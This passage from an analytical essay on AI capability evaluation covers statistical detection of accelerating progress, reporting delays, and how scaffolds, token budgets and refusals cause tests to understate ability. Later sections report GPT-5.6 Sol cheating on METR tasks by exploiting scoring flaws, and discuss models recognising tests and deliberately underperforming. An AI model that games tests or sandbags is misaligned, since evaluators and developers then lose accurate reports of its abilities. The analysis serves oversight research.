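where σ is the scatter, tᵢ is the release date of each model in years and t̄ is the average release date. For n models spaced Δ years apart, this becomes

SE = σ / (Δ × √(n(n² − 1)/12))

With five models, Δ is one sixth and the square root is about 3.16, so the standard error is 5.7 points a year. The new rate exceeds the old one by 15 points a year, which is more than two standard errors (11.4 points).

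| Releases so far | Months since the first | Two standard errors, scatter of 3 points | Two standard errors, scatter of 1.5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 25.5 | 12.7 |
| 4 | 6 | 16.1 | 8.0 |
| 5 | 8 | 11.4 | 5.7 |
| 6 | 10 | 8.6 | 4.3 |

The analyst typically detects the doubling at the fifth release, eight months after the first. With half the scatter, she needs only three releases, or four months. Chance also affects the slope she measures, so with the larger scatter there is about a one in four chance that she will not have detected the doubling by the fifth release.

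Smaller accelerations take much longer to detect. If growth rose by half instead of doubling, she would need seven releases, or a year, to detect it. If it rose by 30%, an increase METR would not have found surprising at Anthropic, she would need ten releases, or a year and a half.

She could also lower her standard to one standard error. She would then typically detect a change at the third release, but whenever nothing had changed, each check would have a 16% chance of a false alarm instead of about 2%. A developer might reasonably accept that trade if it can tighten its safeguards easily and relax them later, but perhaps not if it would have to stop training its next model.

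In practice, analysts don't know when a change began, and if they pick the date after seeing the scores, they will tend to pick the one that makes the change look largest. Epoch AI guards against this by fitting several curves and comparing how well each predicts data it was not fitted to. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures it examined. But analysts can use this method only once enough models have been released after the change to hold some back for testing, which delays the warning further.

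The illustration's numbers are close to real ones. Epoch AI's index has grown by 14 points a year since September 2024. Its 90% interval runs from 140.9 to 143.7 for OpenAI's o1 and from 142.6 to 147.3 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, implying standard errors of about 0.9 and 1.4 points. Measurement error alone would put the index near the low-scatter case. The rest of the scatter comes from real differences between models, some of which are unusually good for their release date.

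Anthropic drew a trend line through the scores of its earlier best models, which had improved by 13.6 points a year. Claude Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above the line, and Claude Opus 4.7, released later, scored only about 1 point above it. If scores typically vary around the line with a standard deviation of 3 points, Mythos Preview was just under two standard deviations above it, which could have been due to chance. In spring 2026, Todd thought it was too early to tell whether progress had sped up. His caution was reasonable, but METR now dates the acceleration at Anthropic from October 2025, about six months earlier.

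### What is left after a doubling

If the pace of progress doubles, the lead time halves. A dangerous capability that was 24 months away would then be 12 months away, and if detecting the speedup takes eight months, only four months of warning remain.

Reporting delays shorten the warning further. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's August risk report covered the period to 15 July and appeared on 14 August. That delay would leave three months of warning. METR published its review of the report's section on automated research on 5 November, 113 days after the period ended. An outsider who waited that long for a review would have about nine days left, and a month of under-elicitation would use them up.

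In this example, halving the scatter would save four months, while publishing the company's report immediately would save only one. Testing a new model every month instead of every two months would reduce the detection time from eight months to six.

Even a long warning is useful only if the safeguards then work. The Next Web reported that Anthropic ran 133 million exchanges with contractors without its biological weapons filters. The company took eleven months to notice, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the report. Anthropic then retroactively raised its February rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. Although a safeguard failed here rather than a capability test, the case shows that a company can take almost a year to notice a problem in its own systems.

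### The chance of noticing a crossing

A threshold on ability raises a different problem, because evaluators have to notice that a model has passed a fixed level. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, built a mathematical model of this. They place all tests on one scale, ordered by the severity of the danger each can detect. The evaluators' estimate of a model's danger is the highest level that any test has shown it can reach. If the model's true level is y_t and the threshold is y*, the chance that the evaluators have detected the crossing is

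P = 1 − exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from y* to y_t

where r(u) is the sensitivity of the tests at level u. If the sensitivity is the same at every level, this simplifies to

P = 1 − exp(−r × (y_t − y*))

At the moment a model crosses the threshold, the chance of detection is zero. It rises only as later models go further past.

Suppose r is 0.2 per point and models improve by 15 points a year. Evaluators then have a 50% chance of detecting that the models have crossed the threshold by the time they are 3.5 points past it, which takes about three months, and a 90% chance by 11.5 points, which takes about nine months. If models improve twice as fast, these times halve, but the models are just as far past the threshold when evaluators find out. On average, the estimate is 5 points (1/r) too low.

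Gaps in the tests lengthen the delay. If no test covers the 10 points directly above the threshold, evaluators cannot detect the crossing for eight months at the old pace. If the tests are saturated, the gap has no upper end. The blog post on Anthropic's risk report says that in August the company kept its rating for automated research at "low" but with less conviction, because its best task-based tests had saturated.

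Bova and colleagues recommend investing in both tests just beyond the current estimate of ability and tests of much more severe dangers. Tests near the current level keep the estimate up to date, and the harder ones limit how long a crossed threshold can go unnoticed. They blame poor detection mainly on uncertainty about how capabilities will grow and on competition between companies. Either can leave evaluators without good tests or stop decision-makers from acting on good results.

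The model is theoretical, and Bova and colleagues acknowledge that estimating the distribution of results accurately will usually be difficult. They also assume that an AI model always fails tests above its true level. Their evaluators can therefore miss a danger but never report one that doesn't exist, whereas real tests can make both mistakes.

The argument applies equally to research scores and direct tests of dangerous capabilities. But a research score may provide some lead time to offset the delay, whereas a direct test set at the level of danger provides none.

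### GPT-5.6 Sol and the 11-hour or 71-hour horizon

METR's time horizons have wide error margins for the best models. In May 2026 METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's 50% horizon at 16 hours or more, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only 5 of the 228 tasks in METR's suite were at least 16 hours long. If the estimate depended on five 16-hour tasks alone and β were 1, a model that passed two of them would have a horizon of about 11 hours, and one that passed three would have a horizon of 24 hours. METR's estimate is steadier than this because it uses results from all the tasks, but the shorter tasks add little information about a model that passes nearly all of them.

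A gap between two horizons can be converted into time on the trend:

months = doubling time × log₂(h₂ / h₁)

With a doubling time of four months, the interval for Mythos Preview covers about 10.8 months of progress. An evaluator estimating when models passed a 16-hour horizon could be wrong by several months in either direction.

Cheating makes the estimate even less certain. A model cheats when it finds a way to pass a task without doing the work, for example by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. In METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, summarized on 26 June, the model's 50% horizon was 11.3 hours if attempts in which it cheated counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. A third way of scoring those attempts gave 71 hours.

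At a four-month doubling time, going from 11.3 to 71 hours, a factor of 6.3, takes about 10.6 months, and going from 11.3 to 270 hours takes more than 18 months. In the earlier illustration, 10.6 months of progress would be about 13 points on the index, over four times the larger scatter.

METR did not consider any of these figures robust. Longer tasks alone would not resolve the disagreement, because the right score depends on what the model could have done without cheating. Counting a cheated run as a failure understates the model's ability if it could have done the task, while counting it as a success overstates its ability if it cheated because it was stuck. Evaluators could close the loophole and run the task again, but that takes time, and a capable model may find another loophole.

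Cheating can also distort the doubling time because some models cheat more than others, whereas an error that lengthens every human time by the same factor leaves the doubling time unchanged. If the last model in the series cheats unusually often, it could create an apparent acceleration or hide a real one, depending on how cheating is scored.

METR's March 2026 correction to its statistical modelling is a smaller example. It lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell from about 14.5 hours to 12, equivalent to roughly one month of progress on the trend, while its 80% horizon rose slightly, from 63 to 70 minutes. Because the cut fell mainly on recent models, it also lowered the estimated growth rate. For example, a horizon that grew fourfold in eight months would have doubled every four months. If the latest value were cut by 20%, the growth would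 be 3.2-fold and the doubling time 4.8 months.

### From August to November at Anthropic

Published estimates of how much AI accelerates research at Anthropic rose steadily during the second half of 2026. In July, in the system card for Claude Opus 5 (the safety document that accompanies a new model), Anthropic judged that the model did not cross the company's threshold for dramatic acceleration caused by AI. In its August risk report, Anthropic described research as significantly faster with AI than without it, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). Mowshowitz gives the figures from the two system cards that followed.

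| Published in 2026 | Document | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| July | Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 | Threshold not crossed |
| 14 August | Anthropic's public risk report | Significantly faster, but less than 2 times |
| September | Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5 times |
| Autumn | Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | About 1.7 times |
| 5 November | METR's assessment | About 1.9 times on Anthropic's index |

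The rise from 1.5 to 1.9 over about six weeks is weak evidence that progress sped up during that time. The first figure was a minimum, and METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes both of the earlier estimates. According to Infobae, METR attributes the difference from the Haiku card to its inclusion of newer, unreleased models. Each extra model lengthens the line and reduces the error in its slope, as in the illustration. Most of the rise could therefore come from better measurement of the same acceleration.

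Anthropic gave METR access to those models. Axios reports that Anthropic has no plan to release the first of them, Model 2. If that doesn't change, someone who follows only public models will never see that result. METR argued in January 2025 that testing models before public release is not enough, because a model can be dangerous while a company uses it internally.

METR also judged that the public August report understated the acceleration, so noise doesn't explain everything. The public learnt of that judgement 83 days after the report came out. A horizon that doubles every four months grows by about 60% in that time. According to KSL, Anthropic's redactions limited how precisely METR could describe its estimates of the acceleration, so even then readers could not tell how large the understatement was.

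Anthropic could have shortened that delay by changing what it chose to publish, but not by improving its statistics. It had a commercial reason, and arguably a safety reason, to withhold the causes of the speed-up, but publishing a central estimate and an interval would reveal much less about how to copy it.

Outside review of the February report was also slow. METR published its review on 8 May, more than two months later. The risk from that model was probably low, so the delay did little harm, but the same delay would matter a great deal after a wrong judgement about a dangerous model.

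Evaluators who already work inside a company could shorten the process, because they would not have to negotiate access and learn how its data work each time. ETV Bharat quotes Sam McCandlish as saying that Anthropic's planned embedded evaluators are separate from METR's assessment, but that the assessment illustrates why they are a good idea. How useful embedded evaluators' warnings are depends on whether they can publish without waiting for the company's approval.

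### Measures that could move earlier

Another way to get more warning is to measure something earlier in the process that leads to a better model. A company spends money on AI agents and experiments, its researchers find better training methods, and the company trains a model with them. Evaluators then test the model and add it to an index. If researchers find a method in March and the resulting model is finished in August, the improvement can't appear in an index until five months after the discovery.

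One candidate is algorithmic efficiency, which measures how much computing power a company needs to reach a given level of capability. If a training run that needed 100 units of computing power in January needs only 50 in July, efficiency has doubled in six months. Researchers can estimate this from small experiments without waiting for a large model, but improvements that work on small models sometimes fail on larger ones. Anthropic keeps records of its algorithmic efficiency, which METR saw.

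Spending on agents should move even earlier, because researchers have to use the agents before they can benefit from them. It is also easy to count. But a company can spend more because its agents are doing valuable work, because it has given them to more staff, or because they are working on projects that fail. Spending can also stay the same while use doubles, if the price of running a model halves.

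Chan and colleagues propose tracking the capital share of AI research spending, the part that goes to things like computing power instead of people. A company that spends $400 million on research staff and $600 million on computing power for research has a capital share of 60%. The share should rise if AI agents take over work that people used to do. It would also rise if the company bought more chips for larger experiments, so Chan and colleagues recommend reading it alongside other measures, including how researchers spend their time, how the company divides its computing power and how many researchers it employs.

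Merged code has already been partly tested as an early signal. On 8 July, four months before METR's assessment, Kwa published his estimate of researchers' gains from coding tools, based on Anthropic's code figures. But under Redwood Research's formula, the estimate implied progress at only about 1.4 times the old pace, so it did not show that Anthropic was near its threshold.

An early measure loses much of its advantage if it is noisy. Suppose a measure's growth doubles, as the index's does, but five months earlier, and its scatter is 6 points instead of 3. With one reading every two months, the analyst needs 12 months to detect the change instead of eight, so she gains only one month of warning. But a company could record spending and staff time every week, because they don't depend on releases. With weekly readings she would need about six months, and she would detect the change seven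 months earlier than with the index. This assumes that each week's error is independent, which is optimistic for spending, because a company that overspends one week will often do so the next.

Outsiders can estimate some of these figures from public sources, and Chan and colleagues suggest starting with the number of researchers and how computing power is divided. For sensitive data, they propose confidential reports to governments, perhaps combined across the industry. Combined figures would protect each company's secrets but could hide a sharp change at one company. If five companies spent equally on agents and one doubled its spending, the total would rise by only 20%.

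No single early measure would catch every kind of acceleration. Epoch AI linked the April 2024 speed-up to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. AI systems were doing little of the research at the time, so spending on agents would probably have given no warning. A good record of algorithmic efficiency might have, and companies that kept one could check whether it did.

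## How under-elicitation distorts the warning

Most of these calculations take a model's score as an estimate of what it can do, but a test can only set a minimum. A model that breaks into a computer during a test clearly has the ability, but one that fails may lack the skill or may only have needed better tools, more time or another attempt. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) conclude that tests can't show the upper limit of a model's abilities, because evaluators have no principled way to tell whether they have elicited all of them.

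Older results show how large the shortfall can be. On one early hacking benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a common type of memory error. With a new scaffold, the same model exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% when it could try several times. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), METR found in 2024 that on some agentic tasks, how testers set up a model mattered much more than which version they tested.

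The early-warning argument compares two of these minimums. A developer that sees a high research score and a low cyber score may wrongly conclude that research ability came first, when its testers had only elicited more of the model's ability on research tasks. Barnett and Thiergart add that a better elicitation method could raise scores for the warning sign and the danger at the same time, leaving no warning.

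How hard testers need to try depends on the danger they are testing for. To find out whether criminals could misuse a model, testers have to get at least as much out of it as the criminals would. That is not enough when testing for the danger of a misaligned system acting alone, because the system might use abilities that no tester managed to draw out.

### GPT-6 Astra's two scores on the same day

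A recent result shows how much the setup can matter, although the test does not measure AI research. ARC-AGI-3 puts a model in unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, so it has to work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two scores for Astra from the same day in September 2026. Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's Standard harness (another word for a scaffold), which lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. It scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations.

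The harness affected Astra's score more than reasoning effort did. With reasoning effort set to none, Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter, far above its score at maximum effort in the Standard harness.

Unequal setups can also make progress look faster than it is. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes a widely shared comparison between Astra's 99.9% and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from different harnesses. On the Standard harness, which produced Sol's score, Astra scored about 8 times as high as Sol, not 13. OpenAI had already reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that keeping the reasoning and condensing conversations helped GPT-5.6 Sol too, so the older model could have made part of the apparent gain.

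*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) reports a more controlled comparison of three scaffolds across five models, using general-assistant tasks such as browsing the web and reading files. On the harder tasks, Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy was 28 points higher with the best scaffold than with the worst. The size of this gap is uncertain, because it falls to 14 points if runs ruined by a software fault count as failures, and the simplest scaffold also had different tools. Starace predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold, but the results didn't support this, so the problem may not shrink as models improve.

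On tasks closer to AI research, the scaffold has mattered less. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compares METR's general-purpose scaffolds with the coding tools that Anthropic and OpenAI built for their own models. Neither Claude Opus 4.5 nor GPT-5 had a significantly longer time horizon with its developer's tool. Giving Opus 4.5 four times as many tokens (the short pieces of text a model reads and writes) barely changed the result. This is fairly good evidence that METR did not greatly underestimate the two models' time horizons, though METR thought better prompting might moderately improve the developers' tools.

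### Two hours or fourteen

Larger budgets have had very different effects on hacking test results. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI and the security company Irregular found that models released since November 2025 could make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual number of tokens or steps. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Older models had tended to lose track of what they were doing, so a larger budget mostly added cost.

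McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, extended the usual budgets in several other fields.

| Test | Usual budget | Extended budget | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | up to 16 million tokens | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| TerminalBench (work at a command line) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
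| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The software tests gained little partly because their usual budgets were already large enough to capture most of the available improvement. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on software tasks by about 25%. But on AISI's 71 hacking tasks, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens.

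A larger token budget does not help every model. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), an unnamed model regularly ran out of tokens on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, yet a much larger budget brought negligible improvement. A low score can mean either that the model is weak or that its budget was too small, and testers have to raise the budget to find out which.

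A fixed token budget cuts off the longest tasks first, because the number of tokens an agent needs grows roughly in proportion to the time the task takes a person. AISI estimates that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour-long task, and billions for a week-long task. Its simulated network attack "The Last Ones" would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

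Under-elicitation can greatly shorten measured time horizons. With 2.5 million tokens per task, AISI's usual budget, the best models had an 80% cyber horizon of about 2 hours. With 50 million, it was about 14 hours. The progress hidden by under-elicitation, measured in time, is doubling time × log₂(ratio of the two horizons). If a test understates a horizon by half and horizons double every four months, it hides four months of progress. AISI's sevenfold gap hides about 11 months at that rate, or about 13 at the 4.7-month doubling time AISI measured with the smaller budget. In the warning-time accounting, either figure would use up most of an 18-month lead, even before counting time for detection and reporting. The 14-hour figure is rough because the longest task in AISI's suite in May took an expert only 12 hours.

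The shortfall also seems to be growing, because newer models gain more from extra tokens. For models released over the past year, AISI found that the trend in cyber horizons was about 60% steeper with the larger budget. A growing shortfall delays every signal, as a constant one does, but it also makes progress look slower than it is. Suppose a horizon doubles every three months, and over a year the shortfall grows from twofold to sevenfold. That growth hides about 1.8 of the year's four doublings, so the measured horizon doubles only 2.2 times, or about every five and a half months.

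This weakens the earlier evidence that hacking and software skills have been improving at similar rates. AISI's estimate that cyber time horizons double every 4.7 months came from tests with the small budget. If that trend were 60% steeper, the doubling time would be about 2.9 months, compared with 4.2 for METR's software tasks. The software horizons may also be too low, since METR tested larger budgets only on Opus 4.5, but the published evidence suggests that cyber horizons are underestimated by more.

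Extra attempts can also get more out of a model. If a model solves a task 20% of the time and its attempts are independent, it will solve the task at least once in five attempts 67% of the time. McFadyen and colleagues found that letting models submit repeatedly raised SWE-Bench Pro scores by 14.4 points from the first submission to the best result, so even software scores can be well below what a model can do. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated answers raised scores by 25.2 points when models were told whether each answer was right, but by only 9.3 when they weren't. Retrying therefore probably helps more in hacking, where feedback is quick, than in laboratory work.

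Fine-tuning, which is further training on a chosen kind of task, could raise scores further. McFadyen and colleagues didn't use it and relied only on simple, general methods, so even their extended scores are minimum estimates of what the models can do.

### False leads and hidden ones

AI companies draw out research ability in their daily work, because staff who see an agent fail because it lacks a tool will give it one to save themselves time. Daily use doesn't reveal everything. METR, for example, doubted that Anthropic's staff could judge the upper limit of a model they had barely tried. But most dangerous abilities get far less practice. Few employees have reason to make a model better at attacking networks or growing pathogens, so scores in those fields depend mainly on how hard a small group of testers tries.

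Safety training adds to the difference. A model that refuses to discuss pathogens will score badly on a test of pathogen knowledge however much it knows, but it will rarely refuse to debug training code. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), which describes practice among the big AI developers, recommends testing versions that seldom refuse, possibly with extra fine-tuning in the dangerous skill, on the grounds that even attackers with few resources can get round refusals.

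If horizons in both fields double at the same rate, unequal effort shifts the apparent lead by a simple amount:

apparent lead = true lead + doubling time × log₂(g_c / g_r)

g_c is the factor by which cyber tests understate the horizon, and g_r is the corresponding factor for research tests. The table uses a four-month doubling time, and the lead is the time between the dates when the research and cyber horizons each reach a given length.

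| Case | True lead of research | Research tests understate by | Cyber tests understate by | Apparent lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less effort on cyber | none | nothing | 4 times | 8 months |
| Less effort on research | 6 months | 4 times | nothing | −2 months |
| Equal effort | 6 months | 2 times | 2 times | 6 months |

If evaluators put less effort into eliciting cyber ability than research ability, research scores seem to give eight months' warning even though both abilities arrived on the same day. A developer that planned around those eight months would start its safeguards too late. If evaluators put less effort into eliciting research ability, a real six-month lead disappears and cyber ability seems to have come two months before research ability, so the developer might stop watching a useful signal. Equal effort gives the right lead, but both scores are four months late, so only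 two of the six months remain when the research signal appears.

Measurements of token budgets suggest that the false lead is currently the more likely error. Companies declared their research thresholds crossed last, even though testers probably elicited research capability most fully. With equal effort on both, companies might have declared the cyber thresholds crossed even earlier. The opposite error is more plausible for outside evaluators, because research tests can cost much more. AISI's hacking runs averaged about $10 each with 50 million tokens, whereas METR allowed up to $10,000 for a single run of the NanoGPT speedrun. An evaluator with a fixed budget could easily test hacking thoroughly and research superficially.

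For biology, even the direction of the distortion is uncertain, because none of these studies measured how far under-elicitation lowers scores on a weapons-related test. AISI thinks extra tokens help most where an agent can check its own work, as in code and mathematics, which fits the tiny gain on HealthBench. Token limits may therefore hide less capability in biology than in hacking, while refusals and missing laboratory tools may hide more.

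### Models that recognise a test

A model might also score low because it recognises that it is being tested and behaves differently, or even underperforms on purpose. Extra tokens and better scaffolds would not necessarily correct this, and evaluators couldn't estimate the shortfall from a curve of scores against budget.

Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), a study with OpenAI, warns that models' growing ability to recognise tests complicates its results. In one experimental OpenAI training run, which focused on capabilities and included no training against scheming, the rate at which the model showed awareness of being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%. This suggests that ordinary capability training can produce such awareness as a by-product. However, this was a single run, the tests concerned honesty, not skill, and a model that recognises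 a test may still do its best.

Deliberate underperformance would probably distort scores in dangerous fields more than scores in AI research, because a test of weapons knowledge looks like a safety test, while a request to fix a training run usually comes from a researcher doing ordinary work. If models held back only on tasks that look like safety tests, research scores would again seem to rise first. Fine-tuning may reveal abilities that a model is holding back, but Barnett and Thiergart expect this to fail for skills that exceed human ability, because nobody can supply the training examples.

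### Allowing for the shortfall

Developers can leave a safety margin by setting the alarm below the level that worries them. If tests might understate a horizon sevenfold and a 14-hour horizon would be dangerous, the alarm should go off at two hours. Too large a margin is also a problem. If the tests actually understated the horizon only twofold, that alarm would go off about seven months earlier than necessary. The Frontier Model Forum also suggests that developers treat a result as valid for a limited time, since people keep finding better ways to use a model after its release.

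When METR assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it judged that the risk would stay low even if time horizons grew aggressively for another six months. At a four-month doubling time, six months of growth is a factor of 2.8. METR intended that margin to cover future models, but a sevenfold underestimate of the starting time horizon would equal about 11 months of growth, five more than the margin allowed. METR also relied partly on OpenAI's assertions about elicitation, which outsiders could not check.

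A developer can avoid estimating how far tests understate a model's ability by assuming that the model has the ability, as Anthropic did for known biological weapons with Claude Opus 5. The developer may then apply safeguards that aren't needed.

Equal effort across fields would remove the false leads, but equal token budgets don't achieve this, because 10 million tokens reveal most of what a model can do on SWE-Bench Pro and much less of what it can do in hacking. A better rule is to raise the budget in each field until the score stops rising. McFadyen and colleagues call a curve nearly flat if the gain from its last doubling of tokens works out to less than one point per tenfold increase. If a model goes from 57% at 25 million tokens to 60% at 50 million, the rate is 3 / log₁₀(2), or about 10 points per tenfold increase, so the test needs a larger budget. Even when the curve is flat, another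 method may raise the score. HealthBench scores levelled off early as tokens increased, but repeated submissions raised them by 14.2 points.

For cyber, this costs only $3,550 per model, for five attempts at each of 71 tasks at $10 an attempt. Matching the effort of real attackers is harder, because testers have to guess what attackers could spend. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's promise to scale elicitation up to the resources of the relevant attackers, but gives it a lower score because it doesn't specify those resources.

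Real use can reveal capabilities that tests miss, because many more people try many more methods. Examples include the burst of security flaws disclosed around Claude Mythos Preview's launch and the break-in at Hugging Face. But this evidence arrives only after people have access to the model, and waiting for it would be irresponsible in the case of biological weapons. Everyday defensive work would be a safer source. If companies used their strongest models daily to protect their own networks, they might notice new hacking skills as quickly as they notice new research skills. However, *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that larger budgets raised success on attack tasks but did not meaningfully raise it on defensive ones, so a company that watched only its defensive work could miss much of what the same model would do for an attacker.
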